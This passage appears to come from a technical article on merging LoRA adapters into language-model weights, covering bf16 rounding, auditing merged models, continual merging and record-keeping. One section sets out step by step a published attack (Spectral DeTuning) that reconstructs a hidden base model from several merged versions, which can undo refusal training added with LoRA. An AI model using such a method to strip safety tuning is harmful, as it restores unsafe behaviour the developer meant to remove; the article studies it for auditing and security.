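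Merging changes only the scales, so the merged model remains partly separable. An auditor can confirm with a byte comparison that nothing else changed. An operator who recorded the scale change can subtract it to recover the original file byte for byte, which is generally impossible with a bf16 merge. However, changing one scale still alters 16 weights at once. Accuracy was about the same as with training on rounded weights, except that results were unstable for generating database queries from text. On that task, two runs that the researchers considered sound differed by nearly twenty points on one model.

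### What the original base reveals

An auditor who has both the merged model and the original base can subtract the base weights from the merged weights, as *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) does for fully fine-tuned models. If the difference has only a few strong directions per matrix, the developer probably used LoRA.

After a bf16 merge, the difference between the merged and base weights also contains full-rank rounding errors. Consider a 4096 by 4096 matrix with weights near 0.1, and an update with 16 singular values of 1. A typical entry of this update is about 0.00098, or twice the gap between adjacent bf16 values near 0.1. The rounding errors lie between −0.000244 and +0.000244 and behave much like random noise, whose singular values would reach about 0.018. The auditor sees 16 large singular values and many small ones, and can conclude that the update had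 rank 16.

If the 16 singular values were each 0.1, a typical entry of the update would be about 0.0001, less than half the gap between adjacent representable values. Rounding would erase most of the update and leave changes scattered over individual weights. Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights would then show which weights changed, but would be a poor guide to the adapter's rank or directions.

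An approximate ΔW can still be worth measuring. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) examines 210 fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on one to six images, and uses the norm and singular values of ΔW to infer how many. The study had access to the LoRA updates themselves, whereas subtracting the rounded base weights from the rounded merged weights gives a noisier ΔW.

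#### The sum does not determine its parts

After several adapters are merged, subtracting the base weights gives only the sum of their updates. The two adapters in the stacking example were B₁ = (1, 2, 0) with A₁ = (2, 0, 1), and B₂ = (0, 0, 1) with A₂ = (1, 1, 0). Their updates sum to a matrix with rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The pair B₁ = (1, 2, 1) with A₁ = (2, 0, 1), and B₂ = (0, 0, 1) with A₂ = (−1, 1, −1), has the same sum, so the merged weights don't show which pair the operator used. The first adapter leaves the third output unchanged in the original pair but changes it in the alternative pair.

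If an operator merged three adapters in sequence and saved the model after each merge, subtracting each saved version from the next recovers the second and third updates, apart from rounding. Recovering the first update also requires the original base model.

Later changes to the merged weights can hide the update's low rank altogether. Full fine-tuning after the merge adds a full-rank difference. Quantization adds rounding errors far larger than those of bf16. In the NVFP4 example, the gap between 0.06 and 0.08 is about 80 times the gap between neighboring bf16 values near 0.06.

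### Recovering the base without a copy of it

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that several merged models from the same base can be enough to reconstruct the original weights, even when those weights are private. They presented this as a security problem because a company might use LoRA to make a model refuse harmful requests, then publish only merged versions on the assumption that nobody can recover the unsafe original.

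Their method, Spectral DeTuning, needs several models that started from the same base, each with its own LoRA update merged in. For each matrix, it works as follows:

1. Average the merged matrices to get a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each merged matrix and keep only the r strongest singular directions of the difference. This is the current estimate of that model's update.
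3. Subtract each estimated update from its model and average the results to get a better guess at the base.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few hundred rounds, allowing only rank 1 at first and raising the limit gradually to r.

No step requires training data or running the model. On a cluster of ordinary desktop GPUs, recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes.

Two merged models are not enough to determine the base weights. Their difference contains both updates, and many pairs of low-rank updates fit it equally well, each pair implying a different base. A third model narrows this down, because directions that appear in both the difference between models 1 and 2 and the difference between models 1 and 3 must belong to model 1's update. In practice, the researchers used more than three models. The table gives the average base-10 logarithm of the squared error per weight, so each drop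 of 2 means that the typical error is ten times smaller.

| Original model | Merged models used | Error of one merged model | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, after instruction training | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, after preference training | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website, so the method also works on adapters that were not made for the experiment. The recovered Mistral model gave nearly the same answers as the original. Recovery is harder at higher ranks. In two sets of tests on ViT, the error was below −15 at rank 8 but rose to −4.8 and −9.6 at rank 32, and −4.8 is hardly better than no recovery.

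The attacker can work out the adapters' ranks by comparing the merged models. Subtracting one merged model from another gives a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of their adapters' ranks. If three models have pairwise differences of rank 40, 72 and 96, the adapters have ranks 8, 32 and 64. A linear program correctly recovered the ranks from such sums in hundreds of combinations. Subtraction also reveals a model built on a different base, because its difference from the others has full rank. This check identified a model built on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that the researchers had mixed in.

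An auditor of a continually updated model will rarely meet these conditions. If each merge builds on the last, every merged version contains the first update, so the method can't distinguish the original base from the base plus that update. The method suits an operator who merged a different adapter into each of several copies of the base, for example one per customer.

Rounding is another limit on recovery. The recovered weights are accurate to roughly a hundred-millionth or better, much finer than the gaps between bf16 values, so the researchers must have attacked merged weights stored in a more precise format. Their results don't show how well the method works on models rounded to bf16. They also knew of no family of foundation models whose published versions differed from a hidden base only by LoRA updates.

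### Merging again and again

Continual merging combines a stream of updates into one permanent model. An operator can preserve the released model by merging the updates into a shared adapter instead of into the base weights.

#### Into one shared adapter

The method that Qiao and Mahdavi propose, called SLAO, keeps the base frozen and merges each new task into a single adapter. Training for a new task starts from the B of the previous task and from a version of its A with rows at right angles to one another. After task i, the shared adapter takes the new A as it is and moves its B part of the way towards the new one:

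B(shared) = B(shared) + (1/√i) × (B(new) − B(shared))

The step covers half the distance at the fourth task and a quarter at the sixteenth, so later tasks cannot overwrite everything at once. The developer keeps two adapters regardless of the number of tasks, while O-LoRA, which pushes adapters to be orthogonal to one another, keeps one per task.

Qiao and Mahdavi tested Llama-2-7B-chat on two long sequences of tasks, and averaged the scores over several task orders.

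| Method | Fifteen classification and comprehension tasks | More varied tasks, including summarising and dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on each task in turn | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| O-LoRA | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| SLAO | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| SAPT-LoRA, which keeps old adapters and generates imitation data for old tasks | 81.9 | 50.9 |
| One adapter trained on all tasks together | 78.1 | 45.2 |

SLAO did best among the methods that use no data from earlier tasks, but SAPT-LoRA did much better. Adapters are small, so storing two instead of fifteen is a modest benefit for most operators.

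Detaching the shared adapter still restores the released model exactly, but it is impossible to remove a single task from the adapter, because each merge blends the B matrices and discards the older A matrix. Archived copies can only restore the shared adapter to an earlier state, as with Macaron-V1's revisions.

#### Into the base weights

Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, published a design for merging into the base weights themselves. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2025), in *Write small, learn forever*, wanted a model that seems to learn while people use it. They propose the following cycle:

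1. The server runs the model with a rank-1 adapter attached, and training on the same GPUs keeps updating the adapter.
2. Every few seconds, or when traffic falls, the system merges the adapter into a spare copy of the model.
3. It runs a quick test on the spare copy and sends traffic there.
4. It keeps the most recent updates, with notes on what produced them, in a buffer of fixed length for rollback.

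The article is a design sketch and reports no measurements of such a system. It argues that merging after every small step gives nearly the same weights as adding up the steps and merging them once. The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, but bf16 rounds. If the weight 0.10009766 from the earlier example receives ten updates of 0.0002 and the system merges them one at a time, each sum rounds back to the original value and the weight never changes. If the system adds the updates first, the total of 0.002 moves the weight to 0.10205078, four representable values higher. O'Neill and colleagues suggest a high-precision buffer of pending changes for quantized models. A bf16 model with updates this small would need one too.

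A fixed-length buffer also limits rollback. At one merge every ten seconds, a buffer of 1,000 updates covers less than three hours, so an operator who discovers a fault the next day can't undo it from the buffer. Keeping every update is practical. A rank-1 adapter throughout an eight-billion-weight model takes about 5 megabytes, so a day of merges at this rate takes about 45 gigabytes.

Without the adapter files, the updates soon become impossible to tell apart. Each has rank 1, but if they point in different directions, the rank of their sum grows with every merge. After several thousand merges, the total change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have full rank and look no different from full fine-tuning.

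The article opens with caveats from O'Neill and colleagues about their own idea. They write that continuous merging doesn't let you "be as modular", because adapters that are kept separate could be swapped on one base model to serve several customers. They also say that forgetting remains a problem, that the design probably suits narrow and stable tasks, and that they are no longer sure LoRA is the right approach to continual learning.

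### Records that keep merged updates auditable

An operator can merge adapters for speed and still remove one later by merging the others into a fresh copy of the original base. This also avoids the small errors of unmerging. Any adapter trained after the unwanted one was merged has to be retrained first, as with stacked adapters. The operator can rebuild the model this way only if they have kept four things.

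**The original base.** The operator needs the actual files, since a hash can confirm a copy but can't replace a lost one.

Every adapter belongs in the archive with its scale, even one that seemed to have no effect after rounding. If it is merged together with others, its small changes could push some weights past half the gap between representable values and change how they round.

The order in which adapters are merged can affect the result for weights near a power of two. If an operator adds 0.0009 to 0.12451172 and then subtracts 0.0006, rounding after each step, the result is 0.12451172. In the opposite order, it is 0.125. Whether the adapters are added together or one at a time matters far more, as the ten updates of 0.0002 showed, so the record should state which adapters the software added in one operation.

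The merged weights can depend on the merge software, its version, and the hardware and number format it used. Suppose a bf16 weight is 0.09960938 and the adapter adds 0.0002445, slightly more than half the gap to the next bf16 value. Software that adds the two at 32-bit precision and then rounds once to bf16 stores 0.10009766. Software that first rounds the update ΔW to bf16 gets exactly half the gap, and the standard rule for ties then leaves the weight at 0.09960938.

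The way a library merges an adapter can change between releases. *Cast to fp32 if using bf16 weights on cpu during merge_and_unload* (snarayan21, 2024) changed how Hugging Face's library merges bf16 weights on CPUs, so that it converts them to 32 bits, merges, and converts back. The change was made for speed, since merging a small model took 8.8 seconds in bf16 and 0.14 seconds in 32-bit. The maintainers accepted it in July 2024, so an auditor who repeats an older merge with a current version may get slightly different weights.

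If the operator also records the model's hash after each merge, the auditor can find the first merge where a rebuild doesn't match. The mismatch could come from different software or from an adapter missing from the archive. To tell these apart, the auditor can subtract the rebuilt weights from the recorded ones. Scattered differences of one gap between adjacent floating-point numbers suggest rounding, while a difference concentrated in a few singular directions suggests an unlisted update.
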